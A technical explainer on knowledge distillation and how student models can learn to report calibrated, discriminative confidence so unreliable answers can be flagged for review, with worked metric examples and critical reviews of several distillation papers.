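# Uncertainty-aware knowledge distillation: training small models to flag their unreliable answers

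## Distillation, confidence and the decision to flag an answer

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, so it costs less to run and answers faster. Developers use distillation to fit most of a large model's ability onto a phone or into a service with heavy traffic. In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil compressed an ensemble, a group of models whose answers are combined, into a single network. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and its usual form.

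A student model generally makes more mistakes than its teacher. Those mistakes would do less harm if the student could flag the answers that are likely to be wrong, because a person or a stronger model could then check only those. Whether distillation can teach a student to do this depends first on what passes from teacher to student.

### Soft targets and written answers

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes ends by computing a score, called a logit, for every class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

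qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, and T is a number called the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Suppose a network computes logits of 10 for "car", 4 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot" from a photograph of a BMW. At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.997, 0.0025 and 0.00005. At T = 5 they are 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09.

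Hinton and colleagues used the example of a BMW to explain why the small probabilities matter. A good classifier will hardly ever mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. The ratio between the two probabilities reflects some of what the network has learned about which things are similar. At a temperature of T = 1, these probabilities are too close to zero to influence training. Raising the temperature makes them large enough for a student to learn from. The teacher's probabilities for all the classes are called soft targets when they replace the single right answer as the training target.

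The student minimises a loss with two terms:

L = α · T² · H(p, q) + (1 − α) · H(y, q₁)

H(a, b) = −Σᵢ aᵢ log bᵢ is the cross-entropy, which for a given target a is smallest when b equals a. In the first term, p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, both at temperature T. In the second term, y assigns probability 1 to the correct label, and q₁ is the student's output at T = 1, the temperature at which it will run after training. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a much lower weight on the labels than on the soft targets. The factor T² compensates for the gradients from the soft targets, which shrink roughly as 1/T². Without it, raising the temperature would shift the balance towards the labels.

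The gradient of H(p, q) with respect to a student logit is (qᵢ − pᵢ) / T. This matters for flagging because the gradient is zero only where the student's probability equals the teacher's. If the teacher gives an answer a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.9, the loss pushes the student's probability down. So a student that fits its soft targets well should reproduce the teacher's uncertainty as well as its answers.

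The original experiments show how much a student network can learn from its teacher's soft targets. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a small network trained on labels alone made 146 errors on the test images. The same network made 74 when it was also trained to match a larger network's soft targets at a temperature of 20, and the larger network made 67. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test. After they raised one parameter, its bias for the class "3", the total fell to 109, with 14 errors on threes. The student had learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

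The teacher's probabilities can still be wrong. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) points out that ordinary training often makes the teacher overconfident, and that the student learns its sharp probability peaks, including those on wrong answers, even after softening.

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes a softmax over its whole vocabulary at each step, so the soft-target loss applies token by token. But computing this loss requires access to the teacher's probabilities. A common alternative is to train the student to reproduce answers the teacher has written. Researchers at Stanford University made Alpaca this way in March 2023, by training Meta's LLaMA model on 52,000 demonstrations that cost under $500 to generate with an OpenAI model.

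A written answer conveys much less of the teacher's doubt. Suppose the teacher would answer a question with "1912" in 60 attempts out of 100 and "1913" in the other 40. If the training set contains only one attempt, the student learns from a single date presented as certain. According to *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026), students trained on one response per question end up with overly narrow distributions over answers, and averaging several responses reduces the noise.

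### Two meanings of "uncertainty-aware distillation"

"Uncertainty-aware knowledge distillation" has two meanings. In most papers, uncertainty controls the training. The student follows the teacher closely where the teacher seems confident and loosely elsewhere, with the aim of making the student more accurate. In others, the student learns to report its own uncertainty. Flagging requires this second kind, because only reported uncertainty gives users a reason to check one answer rather than another.

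Gore, Dey and Mishra (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Dual-Student Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Image Classification*, use about the simplest weighting there is. They multiply the teacher's term in the loss by

w(x) = 1 − H(x) / log C

where H(x) is the entropy of the teacher's probabilities, a measure of how evenly they spread, and C is the number of classes. The weight is 1 when the teacher puts everything on one class and 0 when it spreads its probability evenly over all of them. The scale is a lenient one. With 100 classes, a teacher torn equally between two of them still gets a weight of 0.85. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose from 81.86% to 83.84% for one student, though the new set-up also had two students learning from each other, so the weighting can account for only part of the gain.

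More elaborate versions have the same aim. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Models*, add a small network that predicts how strongly the student should follow the teacher on each example, and report better scores on visual question answering. Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026), in *Distilling What Matters*, skip a training update when the teacher is unusually uncertain and the student is not. They had found that in one pair of language models the teacher's guidance brought a median gain of 4% where the teacher was confident and 0.5% where it was uncertain. Their main tests measure overlap with reference answers, success on code and mathematics problems, and factuality as graded by another language model. They use the term "calibration", but their theorem is about the student's entropy approaching the teacher's and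 does not establish whether either model's probabilities match how often it is right. *I-SDPO* (2026) also gives more weight to low-entropy targets, but acknowledges that weighting only reduces exposure to uncertain targets and cannot correct a teacher that is confidently biased.

In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) use a language model's consistency to estimate how likely its answers are to be correct. They sample 100 answers to each question, merge those that mean the same, and count how often each one comes up. On questions with known answers, they then fit a curve from frequency to the actual chance of being correct. They use this estimate to give each answer one of five labels, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and train the model on its own labelled answers. Afterwards, the model answers once and appends a label. The teacher and student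 are the same model, but the student estimates reliability in one attempt instead of 100.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is a number meant to give the probability that an answer is correct. For a classifier, it is usually the largest softmax probability. A language model can also write its confidence in the reply, as in "Confidence: 0.85". This is stated confidence, which papers call verbalized confidence.

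Confidence can be good or bad in two separate respects. One is calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. In the standard illustration, from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should contain 80 correct ones. Formally, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p. Since a finite test cannot check every value of p, the usual measure groups the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

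ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

This is the expected calibration error. Bₘ is the set of answers in bin m, n is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in the bin. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier had an average confidence well above its accuracy, while the two matched closely for a five-layer network designed in 1998. They preferred to correct this with temperature scaling, which uses held-out examples to choose one softmax temperature, the parameter T also used in distillation, without changing the trained network.

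The other respect is discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half a win. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

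A third measure, the Brier score, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²

with cᵢ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. It responds to calibration and discrimination together, which sounds like an advantage until one tries it on extreme cases. Consider two students that are both right 85% of the time. One always gives a confidence of 0.85. The other gives 0.99 when it is right and 0.98 when it is wrong.

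| Student's confidence | ECE (ten equal bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.85 | 0 | 0.1275 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 when right, 0.98 when wrong | 0.1385 | 0.1441 | 1 |

The constant student scores better on both ECE and the Brier score, but it is useless for flagging because it gives no reason to check one answer before another. Flagging every answer where the other student's confidence is below 0.985 catches all of its errors and none of its correct answers. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) notes that the Brier score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part, the latter reflecting how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The constant student's 0.1275 is all refinement, while the other student's 0.1441 is all miscalibration. Miscalibration is easier to fix. Held-out answers would show that 0.98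 always goes with an error, and one could then relabel the two values as 0 and 1, much as Hinton and colleagues recovered the missing 3s by changing one number. Relabelling the constant student's single value would still not separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about ECE in *CALIBER*. Something close to the constant student also occurs in practice. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) tested temperature-scaling methods on language models and found that they mostly settled on temperatures between 5 and 10, which lowered confidence on all questions alike, towards the average accuracy. ECE looked competitive, but AUROC remained unsatisfactory.

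There is also a case against relying on AUROC. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers it less useful for deployment because it stays the same when a model inflates all its confidences by the same amount. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, call the same insensitivity a major flaw in another ranking-based measure. This matters when a reader sees "85%" beside an answer, or when a rule weighs the chance of error against the effort of a check, because the stated confidence then has to match the actual chance of being correct. Ranking is enough when a reviewer only has time for the 200 most doubtful answers in every 1,000. Flagging therefore always needs discrimination, while only some uses also need calibration, which is often easy to add.

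By that standard, Hager and colleagues report a real gain, but accuracy fell. Simply asking Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, for its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.548 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, which is barely better than chance. After uncertainty distillation, AUROC rose to 0.743, but accuracy fell from 61.3% to 53.2%. On SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, the same model's AUROC rose from 0.545 to 0.784 and its accuracy fell by about three points. The gain in AUROC has to be weighed against the extra errors, so the distilled student is not obviously better overall.

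Finlay and colleagues distinguish two kinds of confidence, the chance that a model will solve a question, judged before it starts reasoning, and the chance that the answer it has just produced is correct. They train the early estimate against the share of several attempts that succeed, and the late one against whether the single answer is correct. An early estimate could avoid an attempt that is likely to fail, but it cannot account for mistakes made during reasoning. They also keep a separate reward for correct answers, since a model rewarded only for calibration could score well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

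### From a score to a flag

Flagging an answer means marking it for review because the student's confidence in it falls below a threshold. Coverage is the share of answers that go out without review. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes the usual way to set the threshold, which is to choose a coverage, say 80%, compute the student's confidence on held-out examples, and use the 20th percentile of those values. TheQUANTITY to watch is the selective error rate, the share of unreviewed answers that are wrong. Lowering coverage generally lowers this rate, provided that the student tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

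Suppose a student gives 1,000 answers, 150 of them wrong, and flags 200, of which 90 are wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| All answers | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 80%, and the selective error rate is 60 in 800, or 7.5%, half of the original 15%. A reviewer then checks the 200 flagged answers, corrects 80% of the wrong ones and changes none of the right ones. That removes 72 errors and leaves 78.

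The fair comparison is with the same reviewer spending the same effort on 200 answers picked at random. About 30 of those would be wrong, the reviewer would correct 24, and 126 errors would remain. The flag therefore leads to 48 more corrections than random checking. The constant student from the previous example can do no better than 126 remaining errors. A student with perfect ranking would place all 150 errors among the 200, and the reviewer would leave 30. The flag thus achieves half of the possible improvement over random checking. Treated as a two-level confidence score, it has an AUROC of about 0.74, which happens to be close to what Hager and colleagues measured on MMLU.

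The result also depends on the reviewer's accuracy. If the reviewer wrongly changed one in ten of the 110 correct flagged answers, the number of errors would rise by 11, to 89.

### Abstaining, warning and escalating

Review is one of several possible responses to a flag. Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish systems that withhold an answer, those that pass the case to another model, those that pass it to a human expert, and those that only inform the user. They also sort abstentions by whether the cause is an ambiguous input or one unlike the training data.

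The effect of the same 200 flags depends on how the system responds to them. If it abstains, 800 answers go out, including 60 errors, and 200 users get no answer, although 110 of them would have had a correct one. If it warns, all 1,000 answers go out, including all 150 errors. The warnings appear on 90 of the errors and on 110 correct answers, and any benefit depends on what users do about them. If it escalates, it passes each flagged answer to a larger model or a person, whose answer may replace the original. Only escalation both gives every user an answer and can itself reduce the number of wrong answers, but it requires 200 more answers from a more expensive model or person.

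Escalation also changes what counts as a good flag. For abstention, a flag is good if the student is probably wrong. Escalating a question helps only if the student is wrong and the model or person who answers next is right. For this reason, the methods that Ruggieri and Pugnana survey under "learning to defer" often train a score for whether the expert is more likely than the model to be correct. This score can rank the same questions in a different order than the model's own confidence does.

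## How much of a teacher's uncertainty reaches its student

Distillation changes a student's uncertainty whether or not the developer intends it to. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, published in January 2026 by Ziyao Cui and Jian Pei of Duke University, studies this change in linear regression, small neural networks and language models. The paper's results only partly support its main claim, that training on one sampled answer per question makes a student's answers less varied than its teacher's.

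### Variation between students and within one student

Suppose a developer trains ten students the same way and asks each the same question. The spread among their answers is inter-student variation. It comes from chance in training, such as which teacher answers happened to be in the training set. Intra-student variation is the spread among one student's answers when it is asked the same question many times. Cui and Pei argue that, ideally, inter-student variation would vanish and intra-student variation would match the teacher's.

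A deployed system normally contains one student. Asking it the same question repeatedly reveals its intra-student variation, so a rule can flag the questions on which its answers vary. Repeated questions can't reveal inter-student variation, because measuring that requires training several students and comparing their answers.

Linear regression shows how a teacher's uncertainty can turn into this hidden kind. The teacher's answer to an input x is

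y = xᵀθ + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²)

where θ holds the teacher's coefficients and ε is random noise with variance σ². The student fits its own coefficients to n such answers by least squares. If X is the matrix of training inputs, the student's prediction at a new input x* has the variance

Var[f(x*)] = σ² · x*ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x*

across students that learned from different draws of the noise. Doubling the teacher's noise variance therefore doubles the variance between students. In the simplest case every input is the number 1, and the student's prediction is the average of the n answers. The formula then reduces to σ²/n, so 100 answers with a noise variance of 4 leave a variance of 0.04 between students.

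Each of these students always returns the same number for a given input, however noisy its teacher was. The teacher's noise has become an error in the student's coefficients that can't be detected from the student's output.

Cui and Pei checked the formula on 506 records of Boston house prices, training 1,000 students at each noise level. The variance between students grew roughly in proportion to the teacher's noise for linear regression and faster for neural networks. Prediction error also rose for both types of model.

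### The experiment with GPT-2

A language model can give varied answers to the same question, so its students could in principle inherit that variation. To test this, Cui and Pei fine-tuned GPT-2 on BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions with expert answers, then distilled it into ten copies of DistilGPT2, a smaller version of the model. All ten started from the same weights and learned from one sampled answer per question. Cui and Pei repeated the experiment at several teacher temperatures to make the teacher's answers more or less varied. To compare answers, they used a separate model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

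Raising the teacher's temperature hardly changed the variance between students, so the regression result did not carry over. In a separate test, small random changes to the starting weights made the students differ much more. The students' answers were noticeably less spread out than the teacher's. The evidence is a plot of 1,000 answers from the teacher and 1,000 from one student, with the embeddings reduced to one dimension. Cui and Pei report the same pattern for other students.

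### Does one sampled answer narrow the student?

Cui and Pei explain the narrowing by saying that a student who sees one draw from the teacher's distribution learns one of its peaks. For a single question this sounds right, but it overlooks what the student learns from all the questions together. The loss on a sampled answer y* is −log p_S(y* | x), where p_S is the student's distribution. Since the teacher produces each answer y with probability p_T(y | x), the expected loss is

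E[−log p_S(y* | x)] = −Σ_y p_T(y | x) log p_S(y | x)

This is the soft-target loss applied to whole answers, and it is smallest when the student's distribution equals the teacher's. The teacher in the earlier example answers "1912" 60% of the time and "1913" the other 40%. If it is equally unsure about 1,000 training questions and answers each one once, about 600 will come with its more likely answer and 400 with the other. A student that cannot tell the two groups apart minimizes its loss by giving the more likely answer a probability of 60%, so it learns the teacher's uncertainty from one answer per question.

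So narrowing needs a further cause, and one is memorisation. Developers usually train on the same set of questions several times. If a question comes with "1912" on every pass, a student large enough to remember the question can keep lowering its loss by raising that answer's probability from 60% towards 100%. Drawing a fresh answer on each pass would weaken this incentive. Narrowing also occurs when developers train the student on the teacher's most likely (top-1) answer instead of a random sample. The likelier answer is then the target for all 1,000 questions, so the student can't learn about the other 40% however much data it gets.

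The appendix to the paper offers a theorem about narrowing. Let H be entropy and let E average over students that received different teacher answers. The theorem states that

if H(E[p_S]) ≤ H(p_T), then E[H(p_S)] ≤ H(p_T)

The proof uses the fact that averaging several distributions gives a distribution whose entropy is at least as high as their average entropy. Hence E[H(p_S)] ≤ H(E[p_S]), and the theorem follows from the assumption. The proof doesn't depend on the number of teacher answers per question, so it also applies to students trained on 500 answers per question. The theorem allows equality, so it does not rule out a student that matches its teacher exactly.

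It does describe what memorisation would do. Suppose 60% of students always answer "1912" and 40% always answer "1913". Their pooled answers match the teacher's distribution, with an entropy of 0.67, but each student has an entropy of 0. The teacher's uncertainty shows up only as disagreement between students, as in the regression example.

Cui and Pei also tested the theorem's assumption, using embedding variance as a proxy for entropy. It held for at least 99.96% of questions at every teacher temperature. This result is better evidence for narrowing than the theorem itself, because even the students' pooled answers were almost never more varied than the teacher's.

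Other results in the paper conflict with this. In a second language-model experiment, 20 students started from the same weights and learned from the same teacher answers. Their answers were slightly more varied than the teacher's, though Cui and Pei consider the difference negligible. They argue that the two experiments don't contradict each other because fixing the teacher's answers reduces its entropy during training to zero. But each student in the first experiment also learned from a fixed set of answers. Whether other students received the same set should not affect how varied its own answers are, so the disagreement between the two experiments remains unexplained.

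Another measure of variety is the average distance between the embeddings of ten answers to the same question. For students trained on one sampled answer, this distance rose from 0.666 to 0.686 as the teacher's temperature increased from 0.5 to 2, so at least a little of the teacher's spread reaches the student. The distance was only 0.505 for students trained directly on the expert answers, so by this measure distillation from single samples produced more variety than ordinary fine-tuning.

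The paper's experiments with small classifiers test top-1 training, because the students learned only the teacher's most likely class. Cui and Pei conclude that entropy was largely preserved, which is true for images of digits, where the teachers were right at least 96% of the time. A logistic-regression teacher had a mean entropy of 0.188 there, and its student had 0.179. But on Covertype, a harder task of predicting the type of forest from map data, mean entropy fell by about half, from 0.800 to 0.408 for logistic regression and from 0.459 to 0.221 for neural networks.

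Cui and Pei call these differences insignificant because the ranges of one standard deviation around the two means overlap. But those standard deviations measure how much entropy varies across inputs, and they are a poor guide to how precisely the test measured the mean. With 10,000 test examples, the drop for logistic regression is more than 100 times its standard error. Top-1 training roughly halved the entropy on the one task where the teacher's predictions had much uncertainty.

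### Averaging and weighting the teacher's answers

Sampling more answers per question can pass more of the teacher's uncertainty to the student. One way to use these answers, multi-response training, keeps all k of them and gives each a weight of 1/k in the loss. With five answers, the student might be trained on "1912" three times and "1913" twice. The sample can still hide the teacher's uncertainty. If the teacher gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, all the sampled answers will agree about 28% of the time with three samples and 9% with five.

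Averaging instead combines the teacher's answers into a single target. If the numerical answers are independent and each has a variance of σ², the average of k answers has a variance of σ²/k. For example, averaging four answers that each have a variance of 4 gives a target with a variance of 1. This makes the students more alike by removing the teacher's spread from the target, so a student trained to predict 1912.4 doesn't learn that the teacher's answers were split between two years.

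Variance weighting also brings in the student's own estimate. The teacher's weight is

w_T = (1/σ_T²) / (1/σ_T² + 1/σ_S²)

and the student's is 1 − w_T, where σ_T² and σ_S² are the variances of their answers. Suppose the teacher's estimate is 10 with a variance of 4, and the student's is 7 with a variance of 1. The weights are 0.2 and 0.8, the combined target is 7.6, and its variance is 0.8, lower than either variance alone. Cui and Pei prove that these weights minimise variance. They do not necessarily minimise error, though. If the right answer is 10, the student's consistent mistake has pulled the target away from it.

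The paper reports results for all three methods on BioASQ, but it does not explain how its averaging works on written answers, which have no obvious average. R² here measures how well the teacher's spread on a given question predicts the student's, where 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none.

| Student's training | Similarity to expert answer | Variance between students | R² with teacher's spread | Average spread |
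|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert answers, no teacher | – | – | 0.151 | 0.505 |
| One teacher answer | 0.319 | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.678 |
| Five answers, multi-response | 0.353 | 0.017 | 0.138 | 0.657 |
| Five answers, averaging | 0.365 | 0.017 | 0.144 | 0.641 |
| Five answers, variance weighting | 0.365 | 0.017 | 0.152 | 0.644 |

Training on more answers brought the students closer to the expert answers. The variance between students rose slightly, although the paper presents lower variance as one of the methods' benefits. The R² column matters most for flagging, because a student that inherits the teacher's doubt should vary on the same questions as the teacher. The best value, 0.152, is about twice that of single-answer training, but practically the same as the value for students that had no teacher.

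Even a perfect R² would not show whether the student's outputs vary more when it is wrong. The study does not test this for language models, but its results for classifiers give a hint. On Covertype, the neural-network student had a mean entropy of 0.183 on right answers and 0.368 on wrong ones, compared with 0.411 and 0.663 for its teacher. Treating the entropies as normally distributed gives a rough AUROC of 0.70 for the student and 0.77 for the teacher. If these estimates are right, top-1 training reduced both the student's entropy and how well that entropy separates right answers from wrong ones, but the remaining uncertainty would still be useful.

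GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 are also very small by 2026 standards. A larger student can memorise more of its training answers, which would encourage narrowing, but it may also generalise better across questions. These experiments don't show which effect is larger.

### Reshaping an overconfident teacher

Copying the teacher's uncertainty faithfully helps only if that uncertainty is appropriate for the student. A teacher may be overconfident because of how it was trained, or because it has information that the student will lack. Shum, Xu and colleagues were concerned that fine-tuning had left the teacher, a language model, badly calibrated. In 2024 they proposed FIRST, which adjusts the probabilities of the teacher's few most likely tokens before the student learns from them.

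Calibrated Uncertainty Distillation, the method that *Trust the uncertain teacher* introduced in February 2026, intervenes twice. It first retrains the teacher, a text classifier, with the loss

L = −λ₁ log p_y − λ₂ (1 − p_y)^γ log p_y − λ₃ w(x) H(p)

where p_y is the probability of the correct class and the λs are fixed weights. The first term is ordinary training. The second concentrates on hard examples. With γ = 10, the value used in the main experiments, the factor (1 − p_y)^γ is 0.35 when the correct class has a probability of 0.1 and only 0.001 when it has 0.5. The last term rewards entropy, with a weight w(x) that is larger where p_y is low. As a result, the teacher spreads its probability more widely on difficult inputs.

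The second intervention corrects the teacher's remaining mistakes. If the teacher's top class is wrong, the method moves some probability from that class to the correct one. The amount is the smaller of half the wrong class's probability and 0.7 times the gap between the two classes. For a teacher that gives 0.8 to a wrong class and 0.1 to the correct one, the two values are 0.40 and 0.49, so the method moves 0.40. The student then learns from a probability of 0.4 for the wrong class and 0.5 for the correct one, with all other probabilities unchanged. This step requires the correct label, so part of any gain may come from the label rather than from better uncertainty.

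The students were small versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and most of the tasks involved recognising what a user wants. On Banking77, which has 77 kinds of customer request, combining the reshaped teacher with the correction of mistakes raised a four-layer student's accuracy from 80.8% with ordinary soft targets to 91.2%, and its AUROC from 0.83 to 0.92. The reshaped teacher alone gave an AUROC of 0.90, and the correction of mistakes alone gave 0.88. This is the paper's most encouraging result for flagging, but it comes from one dataset and is compared only with ordinary distillation.

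The calibration results are harder to interpret because the main text reports ECE over wrong answers only, where accuracy is zero by definition. ECE is then the student's average confidence when it is wrong, so any method that lowers confidence everywhere will improve it. The appendix gives ECE over all answers. The table compares both ECE figures with the ranges for three other distillation methods.

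| Test set | New method, wrong answers | Other methods, wrong answers | New method, all answers | Other methods, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 0.277 | 0.747–0.858 | 0.359 | 0.039–0.076 |
| CLINC150 | 0.236 | 0.730–0.861 | 0.394 | 0.021–0.066 |
| TREC | 0.566 | 0.870–0.950 | 0.182 | 0.013–0.023 |
| MASSIVE | 0.586 | 0.692–0.833 | 0.101 | 0.059–0.080 |
| AG News | 0.801 | 0.794–0.972 | 0.061 | 0.009–0.047 |

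Over all answers, the method in *Trust the uncertain teacher* has the worst calibration on every dataset. The paper acknowledges that its students are underconfident and argues that this is safer than overconfidence. Whether it is safer depends on the flagging rule. Flagging every answer below 80% confidence would send reviewers many correct answers, while a rule that flags the least confident fifth would be unaffected. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking, so a student with an AUROC of 0.92 and poor calibration is a better starting point than one with an AUROC of 0.83 and better calibration.

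The method helps less when there are few classes. With only two classes, a single number describes the teacher's whole distribution. On two binary tasks, the method raised accuracy by less than one percentage point over ordinary distillation.

### Skipping updates where the teacher is uncertain

CaRE-KD, which Sengupta and colleagues published in September 2026, leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged but changes how the student uses them. It skips some updates and chooses between two losses for each token. When the teacher is at least as confident as the student, it uses KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probabilities and q is the student's. This loss is high when the student gives too little probability to options that the teacher's distribution includes. When the student is more confident, CaRE-KD uses KL(q‖p), which is high when the student gives probability to options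 that are unlikely under the teacher's distribution. This encourages the student to concentrate on the teacher's main options.

To decide which updates to skip, CaRE-KD has to separate data uncertainty, which comes from an ambiguous input, from model uncertainty, which comes from the model having learned too little. It runs each model several times with different parts of the network randomly switched off and computes

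I = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

If every run gives two words a probability of 50% each, both terms are 0.69 and I is 0, because the runs make the same prediction even though the input is ambiguous. If half the runs give one word a probability of 100% and the other half give the other word 100%, the first term is still 0.69 but the second is 0, so I is 0.69.

Training skips an update when the teacher is unusually uncertain and the student is not. The test compares each model's I only with that model's own recent values, so a student can count as confident even when its I is higher than the teacher's. Skipping roughly 50% to 70% of updates gave the best results.

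The method assumes that what a confident student has learned is worth protecting from an uncertain teacher. Sengupta and colleagues checked whether the teacher's answers were less factual where the rule applied. A language model graded the answers' factuality at 25.2 out of 100 there and 28.6 elsewhere, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). They do not claim that the rule identifies false answers.

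For flagging, the more serious problem is that CaRE-KD keeps the student confident exactly where the teacher has doubts. If the student is right, this avoids needless flags. If it is wrong, it loses a warning that the teacher could have given it. The calibration test used GPT-2 students and counted a token as correct only if it matched a single reference answer:

| Training loss | Average confidence | ECE |
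|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖q) throughout | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| KL(q‖p) throughout | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| CaRE-KD, softest setting | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| CaRE-KD, default setting | 0.79 | 0.34 |

The default setting had the highest ECE of the six that Sengupta and colleagues tested. They object that the test counts good alternative wordings as errors and so penalises any confident student, which is a fair criticism of the absolute numbers. They also attribute the low ECE of KL(p‖q) to underconfidence, but in their own results every student's accuracy was between 0.43 and 0.47, so a confidence of 0.67 was already too high. They expressly decline to claim the best calibration on this test, yet they describe CaRE-KD students as "better calibrated" in their conclusion.

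They also measured how the error rate changes as coverage falls. With every loss they tried, answering only the more confident cases reduced the share of errors, so even the overconfident students' confidence scores could help flag unreliable answers. Without an AUROC for each loss, we can't tell whether CaRE-KD ranks errors better or worse than the plain KL(p‖q) it replaces.

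## Distilling a group of models into one

A single teacher's probabilities do not separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty. An ensemble can help separate them, because its members tend to make similarly uncertain predictions on an ambiguous input but different predictions on an unfamiliar one. Running ten or a hundred models on every input takes a lot of computation, so several research groups have tried to distil an ensemble into one student that reports both the average prediction and how much the members disagree.

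### What the average hides

The usual way to build an ensemble is to train the same network several times on the same data, starting from different random weights. The networks tend to make similar predictions where training examples are plentiful, but each network's prediction depends more on its starting weights where examples are scarce. Disagreement between the networks is therefore a sign of model uncertainty.

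Suppose an ensemble has to choose between two classes and its average prediction is 50/50. Every member may have given 50/50, or half of them may have given 99/1 and the other half 1/99. Entropy, measured here in nats (units based on the natural logarithm), separates the two cases:

| Members' predictions | Total uncertainty | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
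| Half 99/1, half 1/99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' average prediction, and data uncertainty is the average entropy of their individual predictions. Model uncertainty is total uncertainty minus data uncertainty, and CaRE-KD computes it from repeated runs of one network.

Ordinary distillation trains the student on the average prediction, π̄, which is 50/50 in both cases. Training it on each member's prediction in turn does not help, because the average of the cross-entropy losses equals the loss on the average:

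(1/M) Σₘ H(π⁽ᵐ⁾, q) = H(π̄, q)

Here M is the number of members and π⁽ᵐ⁾ is member m's prediction. A student with an ordinary softmax output q therefore learns to predict 50/50 either way.

This loss of information may not matter much for catching errors. If the average is well calibrated, the chosen answer is wrong half the time in both cases, and a good rule would flag both. The distinction matters more when deciding what to do with a flagged input, because a stronger model might settle a question on which the members disagree but cannot resolve an input that is truly ambiguous. Disagreement can also reveal that an input is unlike anything in the training data.

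### A distribution over predictions

*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) trains the student to describe a distribution over sets of class probabilities rather than output a single set. It treats each member's prediction as a random draw from that distribution. The paper uses the Dirichlet distribution, which has simple formulas for all the uncertainties in the table above.

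Each draw from a Dirichlet distribution is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. The distribution has one positive parameter per class, α₁ to α_K, and the density

p(π | α) = [Γ(α₀) / Π_c Γ(α_c)] · Π_c π_c^(α_c − 1)

where α₀ is the sum of the parameters and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. On average, a draw gives class c a probability of α_c/α₀. The larger α₀ is, the more closely the draws cluster around that average. With two classes, equal parameters always average 50/50, but they can describe very different ensembles:

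| Parameters | Typical draws | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | Close to 50/50 | 0.688 | 0.005 |
| 1 and 1 | Every split equally likely | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | Mostly near 100/0 or 0/100 | 0.135 | 0.558 |

The student needs no extra outputs for this. It sets α_c = exp(z_c), where z_c is the logit of class c, so its average prediction is the ordinary softmax of its logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged but scales α₀. The Dirichlet student therefore uses the overall level of its logits, which is unused in an ordinary classifier, to represent disagreement. Logits of 3.9 and 3.9 give the first row of the table, and −2.3 and −2.3 give the last.

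### Training on every member's prediction

Malinin and colleagues trained 100 image classifiers from different random starts, ran all of them on the training images and stored every prediction. They then trained the student to make the stored predictions as likely as possible under its Dirichlet distribution. For one image, the loss is

L = −ln Γ(α₀) + Σ_c ln Γ(α_c) − Σ_c (α_c − 1) · (1/M) Σₘ ln π_c⁽ᵐ⁾

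This loss depends on the ensemble only through the average logarithm of the probability its members give each class. If all members give a class 50%, that average is −0.69. If half give it 99% and half give it 1%, the average is −2.31, although the average probability is still 50%. The loss can therefore distinguish these two cases, which ordinary distillation cannot.

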